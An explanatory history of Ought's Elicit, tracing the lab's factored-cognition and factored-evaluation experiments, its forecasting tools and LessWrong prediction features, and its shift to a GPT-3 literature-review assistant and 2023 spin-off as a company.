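# Ought's Elicit: from forecasting tool to GPT-3 research assistant

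## What was Ought working on before Elicit?

Elicit is a web application that helps researchers find and summarise academic papers. It began in 2020 as a tool for turning beliefs about the future into probabilities. Ought, the non-profit that built it, was a small San Francisco lab working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people actually want. In December 2020 Ought began adding features that ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and by early 2022 Elicit was mainly an assistant for reviewing scientific literature. Ought spun it off in September 2023. Both versions grew out of earlier research into whether people and machines can do hard thinking by breaking it into small pieces.

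Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded Ought in 2017. Jungwon Byun joined as chief operating officer in June 2019 and ran finance, recruiting and the day-to-day side of the experiments, according to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019). Ought described itself as "somewhere between a research lab and a startup". The foundation Open Philanthropy gave it $525,000 in May 2018. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* based the case for the grant partly on the judgement of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who advised the foundation and was also giving Ought money. Christiano also had an intellectual stake in Ought's work, which tested an idea central to his own approach to alignment.

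Stuhlmüller described the problem in a 2019 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. Suppose someone who wears glasses is deciding whether to have laser eye surgery and can consult many experts, some of them perhaps machines, who care only about the score the person gives their answers. A machine-learning system in training is in roughly this position with its reward signal. If the person can't tell good answers from plausible ones, they will end up rewarding plausible ones. Waiting for the outcome helps little with such questions, because it can be ten years away and still need interpreting. The person also can't simply check the experts' reasoning, because the experts know more. Machine learning had done well at tasks such as the board game Go, where anyone can see who won. Ought wanted to make it equally useful for questions whose answers are hard to evaluate.

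### Factored cognition

Ought's proposed solution was factored cognition, which means solving a complex thinking task by dividing it into small subtasks and giving each one to a person or model that sees little of the whole task.

A simple example of the idea is a question from one of Ought's datasets about how many cells there are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a tiny frog. One person splits the question in two, asking a second person only for the frog's volume and a third only for the volume of one of its cells. The first person then divides the frog's volume by the cell's. Neither helper needs to know what their number is for, and anyone who doubts the answer can check the two volumes separately. If the frog's volume is hard to estimate, the second person can split that question too, so the work grows into a tree of smaller questions.

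It was an open question how far splitting questions into smaller ones could go. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment about this. A person with 15 minutes and a computer can look up a fact or do a calculation, but has far too little time to learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. The person then gets 100 assistants, equally capable copies who each have only 15 minutes of thinking time but work so fast that their answers come back at once. Every assistant also gets 100 assistants. Christiano's plan for alignment, Iterated Distillation and Amplification, depends on trees like this one. People do the small steps, a model learns to imitate them, and the system calls the model repeatedly. The plan works only if hard questions can still be answered when they are split into such small steps.

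Ought began by testing this on people, since the language models of the time could not do the reasoning. In its December progress update, Ought (2018) described seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten participants each, drawn from OpenAI and similar organisations. In most sessions, the groups worked on reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, and each person usually had 90 seconds for a piece of the work. Questions that take one reader five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. In another experiment, people took ten-minute turns at mathematical programming puzzles and left notes for whoever came next. They made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four. Ought pointed out that this result is hard to interpret because some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone either. Stuhlmüller concluded from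 the year's work that factored cognition looked "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

### From splitting the task to splitting the checking

In March 2019 Ought switched its experiments from factored generation, in which participants split up a task to complete it, to factored evaluation, in which they split up the work of checking someone else's answer. In Ought's example, a grammar exercise, a participant doing factored generation has to list all the nouns in a sentence, while one doing factored evaluation picks the better of two candidate answers, "dog" and "cat".

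Ought had practical reasons for the change. Where experts can already give good answers, assembling those answers from small pieces of work is wasted effort, and checking an answer is often easier than producing it, as with a Sudoku. The trees had also become enormous for any task of interest. Another reason concerned how models are trained. A model can imitate records of people splitting up tasks, but if it can't match them exactly, the records don't provide a measure of how far off it is. A judgment that one answer is better than another can be used directly as a reward.

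In the new experiments, a judge had to decide, for example, what the author of an album review on the music site Pitchfork thought of the record. The judge could read no more than 650 characters, so never saw the whole review. Two experts who had read it each offered an answer. One was honest and the other tried to trick the judge, but neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions, each of which started a new round in which a different judge chose between two new answers. Eventually a judge had to choose without asking any more questions.

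Stuhlmüller used the example of Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. Two experts disagree about whether it could have worked. One says the approach had fundamental problems, and the other says it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. Both sound reasonable to someone who has not read the article. The judge asks for the best argument on one side and learns that the television programme *MythBusters* built a boat from pykrete. Further down the tree, another judge has to decide whether the presenters doubted that the material would work at scale. One expert quotes a passage about pykrete being bulletproof, and the other quotes one in which the team builds a small boat but doubts that a carrier is possible. Anyone can choose between these two quotations, and the result goes back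 up the tree to the original question.

By October 2019, Ought had more than 60 participants working over 150 hours a week on such experiments, but it acknowledged that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably. The staff had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played, but participants mostly found tricks that suited the rules of the game and the album reviews. Mistakes were also a problem, because a single careless judge could make the dishonest expert win. One tree ran for more than two months, through 42 subquestions and 195 assignments to 22 people, without producing an answer. Ought decided to devise the strategies in-house and test them on much smaller trees.

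### The movie-review study

The smaller trees led to the most careful study of the period, which Ought (2020) published in January as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An Ought employee read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false, for example that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The employee then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, and a second employee added quotations meant to undermine it. Each participant saw only one step of the argument, without the review, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The argument passed only if every step passed.

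The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. At least four people judged each step. To combine their estimates, Ought had to choose whether to use the most sceptical one or a middling one, and how high a probability to require. The results below use the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping false ones rare.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
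|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The method did catch invalid arguments. Judges found a very weak step in nine of the arguments for false claims, compared with one of the arguments for true claims. However, more than half of the true claims also failed.

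Ought picked the settings after seeing the data, so the accuracy figures overstate how well the method works. The top row gives an idea of how much, since judges who saw only the claim were guessing, and rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Under three other settings that Ought reported, accuracy for the arguments with subclaims was 67%, 59% and 55%. The results depended so much on the settings because judges gave widely varying estimates for the same step. Their estimates also leaned towards belief even when the claim was false. The arguments had only one to five steps, and the study could not show that longer ones did better than shorter ones. That comparison matters most for factored cognition, because if extra splitting brings no extra accuracy, there is little reason to expect a tree of thousands of steps to handle a question that one person cannot.

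Some of the errors came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", which could also describe teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, but the hints of this, such as a mention of a college graduate, were scattered through the review, and no short quotation contained enough of them to correct the impression. Ought thought that bigger trees and rebuttals in the critic's own words would help with such cases, but it had tried neither.

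Ought also tested whether a machine, rather than a person, could split up the questions. William Saunders led a project with GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, on a set of puzzles called Complex Web Questions. A typical question was what role the actress who played Martha Alston has in *Finding Nemo*. The system broke each question into simpler ones, searched Google for the answers and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the set correctly. On estimation questions like the one about the frog, its steps matched a human's 15% of the time. Ought called these results "initial (weak) evidence" that the approach was promising.

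### Forecasting and GPT-3

Ought stopped the factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019. Its fullest explanation came in August 2022 in Ought's *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum. Asked why the lab was building a product instead of working directly on alignment, the team replied that in the early experiments, choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. When an experiment on film reviews or SAT questions failed, they could not tell whether decomposition had failed or whether they had picked a bad test for it. They also doubted that the findings would carry over to real use. The team was defending a later decision in hindsight, but its account agrees with what Ought had written at the time about how brittle the results were.

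In February 2020, Ought (2020) announced $3.8 million in donations. Open Philanthropy gave about $2.6 million and Christiano gave $900,000. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others gave smaller sums. Ought listed forecasting, along with gathering and weighing evidence, among the parts of everyday reasoning it hoped to automate, but it did not announce a forecasting product.

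Within months, Ought's main project had become judgmental forecasting, which relies mainly on human judgement. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) contrasts this with statistical forecasting, which extrapolates from data, as when Google's algorithms predict advertising revenue in 30-second steps. People turn to judgmental forecasting when there is too little data for a statistical model, because the event is rare or depends on what particular people will do. One of Ought's examples was whether the US Supreme Court would overturn *Roe v. Wade* if President Trump named another justice.

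Such questions had practical value. A firm deciding whether to spend $10 million on advertising is comparing two forecasts, its revenue with the advertisements and its revenue without them. The questions also raised the problem of delegation again. A learning system gets no quick feedback on a long-range forecast, and if it only imitates human forecasters, it will probably not get far beyond them. Ought therefore called the automation of judgmental forecasting a "proving ground" for delegating thinking in general. This automation might need unproven methods, including factored cognition and factored evaluation. It was essential to the plan because human work was too expensive at the scale Ought had in mind. Elicit, the tool Ought built for this purpose in 2020, at first left most of the thinking to its users.

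A way to automate more of it appeared that same year, when OpenAI released GPT-3 on 11 June 2020. Byun and Stuhlmüller explained in an essay for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, that a model of this kind assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a piece of text. For example, GPT-3 gives "cat" a 12% chance of following "The dog chased the", and "man" 6%. It learns these probabilities in training by repeatedly predicting the next few characters of text from the web. An adjustment after each mistake makes the right characters more likely next time.

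Many tasks can take the form of text prediction, such as Byun and Stuhlmüller's example of finding a word from its definition. The input begins with two finished lines, "A quotient of two quantities: Ratio" and "Freely exchangeable or replaceable: Fungible". The third line gives only a definition, of something that sets off an event or change, and GPT-3 supplies "Catalyst". GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion adjustable parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, misses the pattern and continues with nonsense like "A firestorm later". Getting a language model to do a task by showing it a few examples in its input, without further training, is called few-shot prompting. For the frog questions in 2019, Ought had to compile a dataset of worked examples in a rigid format and then fine-tune GPT-2, which meant training it further on that one task. With GPT-3, a developer could try a new task by typing a few lines.

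## What did Elicit do as a forecasting tool, and what became of its LessWrong predictions?

Ought's first forecasting software was Ergo, a free Python library released in 2020, during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Ergo exchanged data with Metaculus, a website that collects people's forecasts and combines them into a community forecast. Ought's *Introducing Ergo* came with ready-made models of confirmed cases, the length of lockdowns and total infections, including untested ones. Metaculus later awarded Ought first place for Ergo in a tournament meant to help El Paso County, Texas, plan its response to the outbreak.

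The main example on the public code page for Ought's *Ergo* library connects three Metaculus questions about 2020: how many people would catch Covid, how many would die of it, and what share of infections would be fatal. People forecast each of these separately, so their answers didn't have to agree. The program picks a number of infections at random from the community's forecast, picks a fatality ratio in the same way, and multiplies them to get a number of deaths. It repeats this 5,000 times to produce a forecast of deaths that fits the other two forecasts, then submits it to Metaculus. The model is crude; for example, it picks the two numbers independently, so it doesn't account for the possibility that crowded hospitals make the disease deadlier when infections are high.

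Metaculus needed a smooth curve and not a heap of 5,000 numbers, so Ergo fitted what statisticians call a mixture of logistic distributions. A logistic distribution is a bell-shaped curve with slightly thicker tails than the familiar normal curve. Adding several together makes it possible to describe a forecast that is lopsided or has more than one peak. The probability that the answer is below some value x is then

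F(x) = w₁ / (1 + e^(−(x − m₁)/s₁)) + w₂ / (1 + e^(−(x − m₂)/s₂)) + …

where each m is the centre of one bell, each s its width and each w its share of the total probability. The shares add up to 1. Fitting the curve means adjusting these numbers until it matches the samples closely.

Ought built Elicit on top of Ergo, with a web form in place of code. Ought's *Introducing Elicit* presented it to Metaculus users in 2020 as "a tool for converting your beliefs into probabilities". The forecaster would think about how the future might go, and Elicit would fit the curve, mix in the community's forecast and submit the result to Metaculus. The first version handled only numerical questions on a linear scale, such as what fraction of American adults would get a flu vaccine in the 2020–21 season. Ought hoped to add support for vaguer beliefs later, such as that an event is more likely in the 2020s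 than in the 2030s, without a figure for either decade.

### Building a forecast in Elicit

Users entered their beliefs as bins, which are ranges of possible answers with a probability for each. For example, someone forecasting the year a new technology will arrive might enter 25% for before 2030, 30% for 2030 to 2050, and 50% for before 2050. The first two figures add up to 55%, so they contradict the third. Someone building a histogram in a spreadsheet would have to resolve this first, and also fill in every other period until the total came to 100%. Elicit accepted all three entries and drew one curve that came close to them, perhaps with 53% before 2050.

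The user could then check what else the curve implied. If they added a bin for 2050 to 2070, left its probability blank and hovered over it, Elicit showed the curve's probability for those years. If that looked too high, they changed an earlier entry and looked again. Ought thought this back-and-forth was useful because people sometimes have a firm view about a particular range and sometimes about the overall shape of the curve. Users could also enter percentiles, such as the year by which they were 90% sure the technology would exist. Elicit ran on Ergo and probably fitted its curves the same way.

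The tool was most helpful for oddly shaped forecasts. A forecast of total Ebola deaths before 2021, for example, had to start abruptly at the number of people who had already died. Users could attach a note to each bin or percentile, and Elicit kept every version of a forecast. Once the answer was known, they could see whether they had missed a consideration or given one too much weight.

In July 2020, Amanda Ngo and Eli Lifland of Ought offered to use Elicit to forecast the answer to any question about a number or date, spending up to an hour on each (*Delegate a forecast*, 2020). They wanted to learn which questions people would delegate, and whether a probability curve conveyed more than a written reply. One parent asked when their daughter's passport would arrive. The forecast, based on government figures for the passport backlog, gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 3 October. It came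 on 7 August. One early arrival doesn't show that the forecast was bad, and Ought did not score the answers as a group.

The exercise did reveal a gap in the tool, which showed a forecast's median but not its expected value, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The owner of a business that sold courses on overcoming procrastination asked for a revenue forecast and got one with a median of $25,000, but wanted the expected value. A plan with a small chance of enormous success can have a low median and a high expected value, so relying on the median can lead a business to reject its best option.

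### The AI timelines thread

In August 2020 Ngo started a discussion on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, with users Ben Pace and Daniel Kokotajlo. They asked people to post a probability distribution for when human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do roughly whatever a person can, would arrive. The Elicit question covered 2021 to 2100, and any remaining probability covered a later arrival or none at all. Participants posted a permanent link to their curve with their reasons, and they could load someone else's curve onto their graph.

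Fourteen people posted forecasts. The machine-learning researcher Ethan Perez put 25% on AGI arriving between 2024 and 2037 through larger versions and combinations of existing methods. He multiplied the chances of three steps to get this figure: 3/4 for a language model with human-level ability, 2/3 for giving it vision, and 1/2 for getting it to act in the world. He put the other 75% on AGI needing fundamental breakthroughs, with 60 points spread evenly over the years to 2100 and 15 left for later or never.

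These numbers give a median of about 2054 when worked out by hand, but Perez's Elicit curve had a median of 2046. Perez later noticed that Elicit's smoothing had made the probability fall towards 2100 when it should have stayed flat, which would pull the median earlier. Fitted curves were convenient, but they could lead users to publish forecasts that didn't quite match their beliefs.

Another participant paid little attention to particular technologies and started from the age of the field. AI research began with a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, 64 years earlier. The participant assumed that anything has a 50% chance of lasting as long again as it already has. Under this rule, the chance of another x years without AGI is 64/(64 + x), which gives a 25% chance of AGI within about 21 years, 50% within 64 and 75% within 192.

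When Ought weighted the forecasts by the votes each received, the combined median was 20 June 2047 and the most likely date was 2 November 2033. Individual medians ranged from 2030 to after 2100. Ought shared the combined figures mostly as a curiosity, because participants interpreted the question differently.

Ought also wanted to know whether the thread had changed anyone's mind. Two people, Pace and Perez, revised their forecasts in the comments, and Ought heard of several others who had done so elsewhere. Perez had first put 5% on AGI after 2100 or never, and raised it to 15% after feedback. Perez said they would have revised their forecast more if there had been a simple way to average curves. Ought then made a combined curve that kept Perez's 25% for existing methods and 15% for after 2100, but replaced the evenly spread 60% with the forecast based on the age of the field. Its median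 was 2040. Perez thought this curve represented their beliefs better, but suspected that it counted some scenarios twice.

Two public revisions among 14 people is a modest result, and without a comparison group Ought could not separate the effect of the curves from that of ordinary argument. Ought attributed the changes to the fact that most people tied the probability in a bin to a specific assumption. Readers could then dispute that assumption, such as Pace's 30% chance that the world would settle into a stable state without AGI before 2100. The graphs also made disagreements easy to find. One participant overlaid their curve on another's and saw that the other person had put far more probability on the next ten years, so the two arranged to talk about it.

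The vague question worked better than Ought had expected, because people's different readings of it showed where they disagreed about what AGI meant. One commenter objected that this made the numbers meaningless, since "AGI" could mean software that replaces most menial jobs or a system that does everything a person can at no extra cost. Jungwon Byun, Ought's chief operating officer, who posts on LessWrong as jungofthewon, defended loose questions, arguing that a very specific one can stop people from predicting at all. Byun thought the conversation afterwards was at least as valuable as the precision of the forecasts. That is a good defence of the thread as a discussion, but the combined median of 2047 still has no clear meaning.

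Ought also noticed that many participants had built the structure of their forecast from scratch. It wanted to offer ready-made frameworks. In one, for example, participants would first consider whether scaling up current methods is enough, then forecast a separate set of dates under each answer. This would save people work and give Ought better data for automating the reasoning.

### The plan to automate forecasting

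Ought described how it meant to do this in *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*, the essay in which it also contrasted judgmental with statistical forecasting. The essay dates from 9 November 2020. The link Ought (2020) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum has 9 October in its web address, but the archive on GreaterWrong (2020), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists the announcement under 9 November.

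At that point Elicit helped people organise their own thoughts. Ought planned for it to take over more of the thinking in stages. It would learn by imitating the reasoning steps that users recorded, and users would accept or reject its suggestions. At first it might suggest a relevant factor or an existing question on another forecasting site. Later it would propose a complete breakdown of a question into smaller ones, and users would mostly supervise. As in Ought's earlier experiments with factored evaluation, a person who could not judge a whole forecast would still be able to check its parts.

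Ought planned to use language models to turn vague worries into questions with measurable answers and to look up how often similar events had happened before. It could already use them to extract the data sources and the rules for settling a question from long Metaculus descriptions. It also wanted a model that could translate ordinary language into a probability curve. A phrase like "Most likely above 50" means different things to different people, so the model would have to learn what each user meant by it, and users would need to be able to correct its guesses.

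Ought still had no proven way to train such a system, which is partly why it regarded forecasting as a place to test delegating thought to AI. The plan also required users to write down their reasoning in a form a model could imitate, which is more work than giving a probability.

### Predictions inside LessWrong posts

Later that month Ought and LessWrong launched a feature that asked readers only for a probability. Ought's *Embedded Interactive Predictions on LessWrong* explained how to use it. A writer typed a yes/no question on the Elicit website, copied the link and pasted it into a LessWrong post or comment, where the link turned into a small interactive chart. Readers hovered over the chart to see other people's predictions and clicked it to add their own. They could remove a prediction by clicking it again.

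Ought gave five reasons for the feature. Making predictions would lead readers to think about how far they agreed with the author, and would give them a record of their predictions over time. Writers would have to reduce their arguments to definite claims, could show how confident they were in each one, and would get feedback on individual claims, which votes on a whole post can't provide. People who emailed Ought to link their LessWrong and Elicit accounts could also add notes and check their calibration, meaning whether the things they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

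Some writers used the charts for predictions about Covid, and others for claims in arguments about AI. Someone also made a chart for predicting whether a particular LessWrong user would, by 28 November, use the feature for anything other than a prediction.

One reader of the announcement asked what Ought was getting out of it. Elicit was meant to learn from users' thoughts and reasoning steps, but the charts collected only a probability for each question, which the reader didn't think would be very useful to Ought.

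Byun, again as jungofthewon, replied that Ought wanted to support forecasting wherever people did it, and that a large stock of predictions could help others answer new questions. Ought might also learn from the feature how to make predicting easier. If writers used it to break arguments into parts, Ought could connect each prediction with the text around it. A model might then learn to read a paragraph and suggest a forecast that belonged there, or a way to turn a loose claim into a testable one. Byun added that the feature was "mostly" a "quick experiment that both teams were pretty excited about".

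The reader accepted the point about reusing predictions and called the rest more speculative. The text around a chart might help a model learn to write good forecasting questions. But that text contains the author's argument, and someone who clicks on 30% may have reasons that appear nowhere on the page. Elicit needed those reasons to learn how people forecast. The reader suggested a richer version in which people would give probabilities for an argument's premises, its conclusion and the links between them. Byun said this was very much the kind of thing Ought was interested in.

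Ought was already turning to a different kind of tool. In *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant*, posted on 16 December 2020, jungofthewon (2020) asked LessWrong users to try a research assistant built on GPT-3. Ought also stopped developing Ergo.

A year later, on 15 December 2021, a LessWrong user reviewing the feature found that the Elicit page for creating questions was down. The reviewer still admired the idea but could not remember any follow-up from the Elicit team. They thought more people might have used the feature if Ought had given dozens of examples and if writers could have created predictions in LessWrong's own text editor.

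Ought eventually shut down the interface that connected the two sites. LessWrong copied all the existing questions and predictions into its own database and made them read-only.

On 30 December 2024 LessWrong released its own version of the prediction feature. *2025 Prediction Thread* (habryka, 2024) introduced it with a set of questions about the coming year. The feature worked much as the 2021 reviewer had wanted. Users could highlight a sentence in a comment and click a crystal-ball icon to turn it into a prediction, and anyone logged in could then assign it a probability. The new feature had no connection to Elicit, but Elicit's name remained in parts of the site's code and in a setting for hiding "other users' Elicit predictions".

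## How and why did Elicit become a literature-review assistant?

The beta that Ought announced in December 2020 was intended for forecasters. jungofthewon wrote that its new features, called actions, would help them "with the earlier steps in their workflow", before they had a number to enter. A user made an action by showing GPT-3 a few examples of a task, and Elicit could then apply the action to thousands of publications or datasets. Some ready-made actions found think-tank publications, datasets, and questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus, PredictIt and Foretell. Another broke a vague question into more concrete ones. Ought hoped that LessWrong users would add more, such as actions that listed the key players in an industry or gave reasons for and against a claim.

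Three months later, in a hiring post in the March 2021 open thread on GreaterWrong, Ought described Elicit without mentioning forecasters. It called Elicit "an AI research assistant" for automating parts of the research process. Users could brainstorm research questions and scenarios, look for datasets and publications, and create their own search engines. By 1 April Byun, again as jungofthewon, had written in a comment that Ought was building Elicit "into a research assistant using language models / GPT-3".

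Ought had not decided what the assistant should do. One use Byun mentioned was sorting the rows of a spreadsheet, for example by marking each organisation in a column as a non-profit, a government body or a company. Ought had also compared Elicit with Google internally to see which was quicker for finding answers or mapping out a new field in five minutes, but Byun did not give the result.

Byun and Stuhlmüller described this period in *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, an April 2024 interview on the Latent Space podcast. The team spent a few months working alongside researchers and trying one workflow after another, including ways to label data and find experts in a field. In early 2021 it built composite tasks, a feature that used GPT-3 to brainstorm research questions and split each one into smaller questions. This was close to Ought's original idea of factored cognition, but Byun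 said it didn't work and was "kind of overwhelming".

Elicit's landing page at the time explained almost nothing about the product. People signed up anyway, and Ought had them fill in a form about why. Many wanted help with literature review, which means finding and summarising published work on a question. Byun was nervous about taking this on and proposed that the team release a feature every week and try to double the number of users every month, so that they would find out quickly if the idea was bad.

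Stuhlmüller built the first version in a weekend. A user could ask, for example, how creatine affects cognition and get back a list of claims loosely based on papers. Often neither the claims nor the papers were relevant. The team printed examples and stuck them on the wall so that embarrassment would push them to improve the tool.

Ought wrote in *Elicit*, its April 2022 plan for the product, that it had spent about seven months building the literature-review workflow, which puts the start at around September 2021. By the end of that year, people outside Ought knew Elicit as a literature tool. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, later recalled that it was one of the first partner applications OpenAI listed in December 2021, and that it used GPT-3 to improve literature searches.

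In their early 2022 OECD essay, Byun and Stuhlmüller wrote that researchers "primarily use Elicit for literature review" and did not mention the forecasting tool. In its April 2022 welcome email, reproduced in Linares's *El GPT-3 puesto al servicio de los investigadores. El mensaje de bienvenida* (2022), Ought called literature review the "main workflow" and pointed new users to it on the home page. The suggested questions included whether mindfulness improves decision-making and how sleep training affects infants.

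Ought seems to have announced the change bit by bit. In *Updates*, the lab's list of its own posts, the 2020 essay on automating forecasting is followed by an undated entry titled "Building Elicit, the AI research assistant", with no entry between them explaining why the forecasting work ended. Byun gave the most direct account in the 2024 interview, saying that the first version of Elicit "wasn't even a research assistant". Documents from the time suggest that Ought widened its aim from forecasting to research in general between December 2020 and March 2021, and settled on literature review that autumn.

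### Why Ought moved away from forecasting

In August 2022 a programmer who was working on a similar library asked Ought why it had abandoned Ergo. The team answered that, through its forecasting work, it had come to think that the bottleneck for many questions was the research and reasoning behind a forecast, which better forecasting infrastructure would not fix. Ought still liked the idea of Ergo, and offered to spend a few hours advising anyone whose successor to it gained five or more regular users.

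This explanation came 20 months after the beta, but Ought had acted on similar reasoning at the time. The December 2020 actions helped people with two parts of research, finding material and breaking down questions.

Ought's 2020 interview with a forecaster then ranked 14th on Metaculus also supports the explanation. The forecaster answered five to ten questions a day, spent only a few minutes on each, and often copied the community's forecast because there wasn't time to do enough research to justify disagreeing with it. A better way to draw probability curves could do little about that. The forecaster did value how Elicit reconciled overlapping beliefs, so the tool had solved a real problem, though perhaps not the one that most limited forecast quality.

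Ought does not appear to have published usage figures for the forecasting tool, or a comparison of forecasts made with and without help on the research. A simpler explanation is therefore still possible, that too few people wanted the tool. The public numbers are small. For example, 14 people posted forecasts in the AI timelines thread.

In the 2024 interview, Byun gave GPT-3 as a second cause, because it could do so many different things that a general research assistant now looked possible. Byun remembered the team recognising the research bottleneck by around the time GPT-3 came out. But Ought was still launching forecasting features five months later, so the team probably reached its conclusion more gradually than Byun's account suggests.

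The bottleneck also explains only part of the change. Byun gave whether China would invade Taiwan as an example of the questions Elicit was first meant for. Forecasting that requires recent news and the history of similar crises. Yet in 2022 Elicit worked best on questions that had been studied through experiments, mostly in biomedicine, social science and economics. The 2020 beta could find think-tank publications, but by April 2022 Ought listed them among the sources it hoped to add to Elicit. Ought probably wouldn't have left them until later if its main aim had still been to help forecasters with their research.

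### Why it chose literature review

In its April 2022 plan, Ought gave demand as one reason for the literature-review workflow. Before the launch, around 30% of the researchers signing up said they most needed help with literature review, by far the largest group. Byun said two years later that "everyone" had been asking for it.

The earlier figure is more useful and a good reason to try the idea, but most of these researchers had put something else first. Ought did not report how many people the percentage was based on. The researchers were also an unusual sample, since they had sought out an experimental AI tool with an almost blank home page. Even in 2022, at least 8% of Elicit's users had ties to effective altruism or the rationality community around LessWrong.

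Literature review had been the founders' first product idea, before forecasting. Byun said they had dropped it because they expected many other people to build such tools. When they came back to it in 2021, almost nobody had built one.

The plan gave other reasons that had more to do with Ought's research. Researchers have high standards and established methods for reasoning, and they often care as much about how someone reached a conclusion as about the conclusion itself. Reviewing literature also comes early in a project, because it is hard to add to a field without knowing what is already in it. Ought could also learn from systematic reviews, in which researchers decide in advance how to search for studies, which ones to include and what information to take from each. It could study these steps, build a model for each one and compare the results with reviews by experts.

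At least one of these reasons predates the product, so Ought didn't think of all of them after the fact, as their close fit with its older interests might suggest. In the comment from spring 2021, months before work on the workflow began, Byun explained how two reviewers screen the titles and abstracts of 1,000 to 10,000 publications, narrow them to about 50, and read those in full to decide which to include. Ought eventually wanted GPT-3 to do both rounds of reading and choose as well as the two experts.

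This doesn't fit easily with the 2024 interview, in which Byun recalled the team's reaction to all the requests for literature review as "I don't even know what that means". The team evidently knew a good deal about systematic reviews by the spring of 2021. Byun may have been remembering an earlier moment or exaggerating for effect, but the comment from the time is better evidence of what Ought knew.

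Ought also argued that Elicit served AI safety. In a reply to an annual review of AI safety charities covering 2021, one of Ought's founders wrote that Elicit tested whether a system made of small, separate steps could keep up with a model trained only on final results. The founder also thought it important for AI to become good at supporting research and policy, because it would become good at persuasion anyway. Both arguments would have applied equally well to the forecasting tool Ought had planned in 2020, so they explain why Ought was comfortable with a literature product but not why it preferred one.

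At least one funder accepted the general case. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, recommended a $358,000 grant for general support. Its summary, *Ought, Inc* (2023), published in July, cites both Elicit and Ought's campaign for supervising how machine-learning systems reach their results. The summary closely follows Ought's description of itself and offers no separate assessment of Elicit.

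In its 2022 plan, Ought still wanted AI to be more helpful for long-term forecasting than for persuasion or military robotics, and it hoped to support questions such as "What is the future of X?" It planned to make Elicit the best literature-review assistant in 2022 and to automate many other research workflows in 2023. From 2025, Elicit was to help with any task involving evidence, arguments, plans or decisions.

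### Growth and the spin-off

When Ought published that plan, about 1,500 people used Elicit each month. Around 150 of them used it on more than five days a month, and 60% of each month's users had used it in an earlier month. In a survey that February, 45% of respondents said they would be "very disappointed" if Elicit went away. Technology companies often aim for 40% on this question, though people who answer surveys are likely to be keener than average. Respondents found Elicit most useful for finding papers and defining research questions, and less useful for understanding the papers.

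By August 2022 Elicit had about 10,000 monthly users, and more than 45,000 people had tried it. Monthly users had grown by about 60% a month since April, which was fast but short of the doubling Byun had aimed for. Ought had done little to promote the product and attributed its growth so far to word of mouth. In September 2023 Elicit reported more than 200,000 monthly users, which meant average growth of about 26% a month since August 2022.

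A product this size needed more staff and money. In August 2022 Ought was experimenting with donations from individual researchers who used Elicit and considering commercial products, such as a service that would let organisations run Elicit on their own documents. By then it had raised large sums from charitable funders, including $5 million from the Future Fund, which the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had financed. FTX collapsed that November and the fund closed.

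In *September 2023*, the designer Maggie Appleton (2023) explained that Ought had struggled to raise enough from charitable sources to hire people and expand Elicit. The founders therefore turned to venture capital. Appleton did not mention FTX, so it is unclear how much its collapse contributed.

In September 2023 Elicit became a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits for its investors but is also legally committed to a public purpose. Ought sold it the intellectual property, and most of the staff moved to the new company. According to Ought's statement, three board members decided to sell: Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ought's early donor Paul Christiano. The board wrote that it had consulted non-profit lawyers and obtained an independent valuation, and that none of the three had a conflict of interest in the new company.

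The board said it sold Elicit because a company could raise the money to expand, which the board thought was the best way to pursue Ought's mission, and because Ought would receive a valuable share of that company. The board did not disclose the price or the size of the share in its statement. Ought would do very little for the next few years, but might resume its activities if Elicit returned profits to its investors.

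The new company raised $9 million, more than twice what Ought had announced in donations in February 2020. The venture fund Fifty Years led the investment, and individual investors included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and the GitHub co-founder Tom Preston-Werner. Some venture capitalists had doubted the market, and Stuhlmüller recalled being told that researchers have no money and that a legal assistant would be a better product. The founders replied that research and development is a huge part of the economy. Four months after launch, subscriptions were bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $1 million a year. By April 2024 the company had 12 staff.

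Byun said in the 2024 interview that becoming a company had changed little in the team's daily work, since it had already been releasing new features every week as a non-profit. The company did plan to be selective about how it made money. Byun expected that it could do this and still succeed commercially, because a research tool that didn't help people find the truth would not sell.

Elicit has since moved further into business research. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview with the founders on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host said that Elicit worked with seven of the 20 largest life sciences companies. Their researchers use it, for example, to compare possible targets for new drugs or to gather evidence that a drug is worth its price. Academics and other individuals are still the largest group of users.

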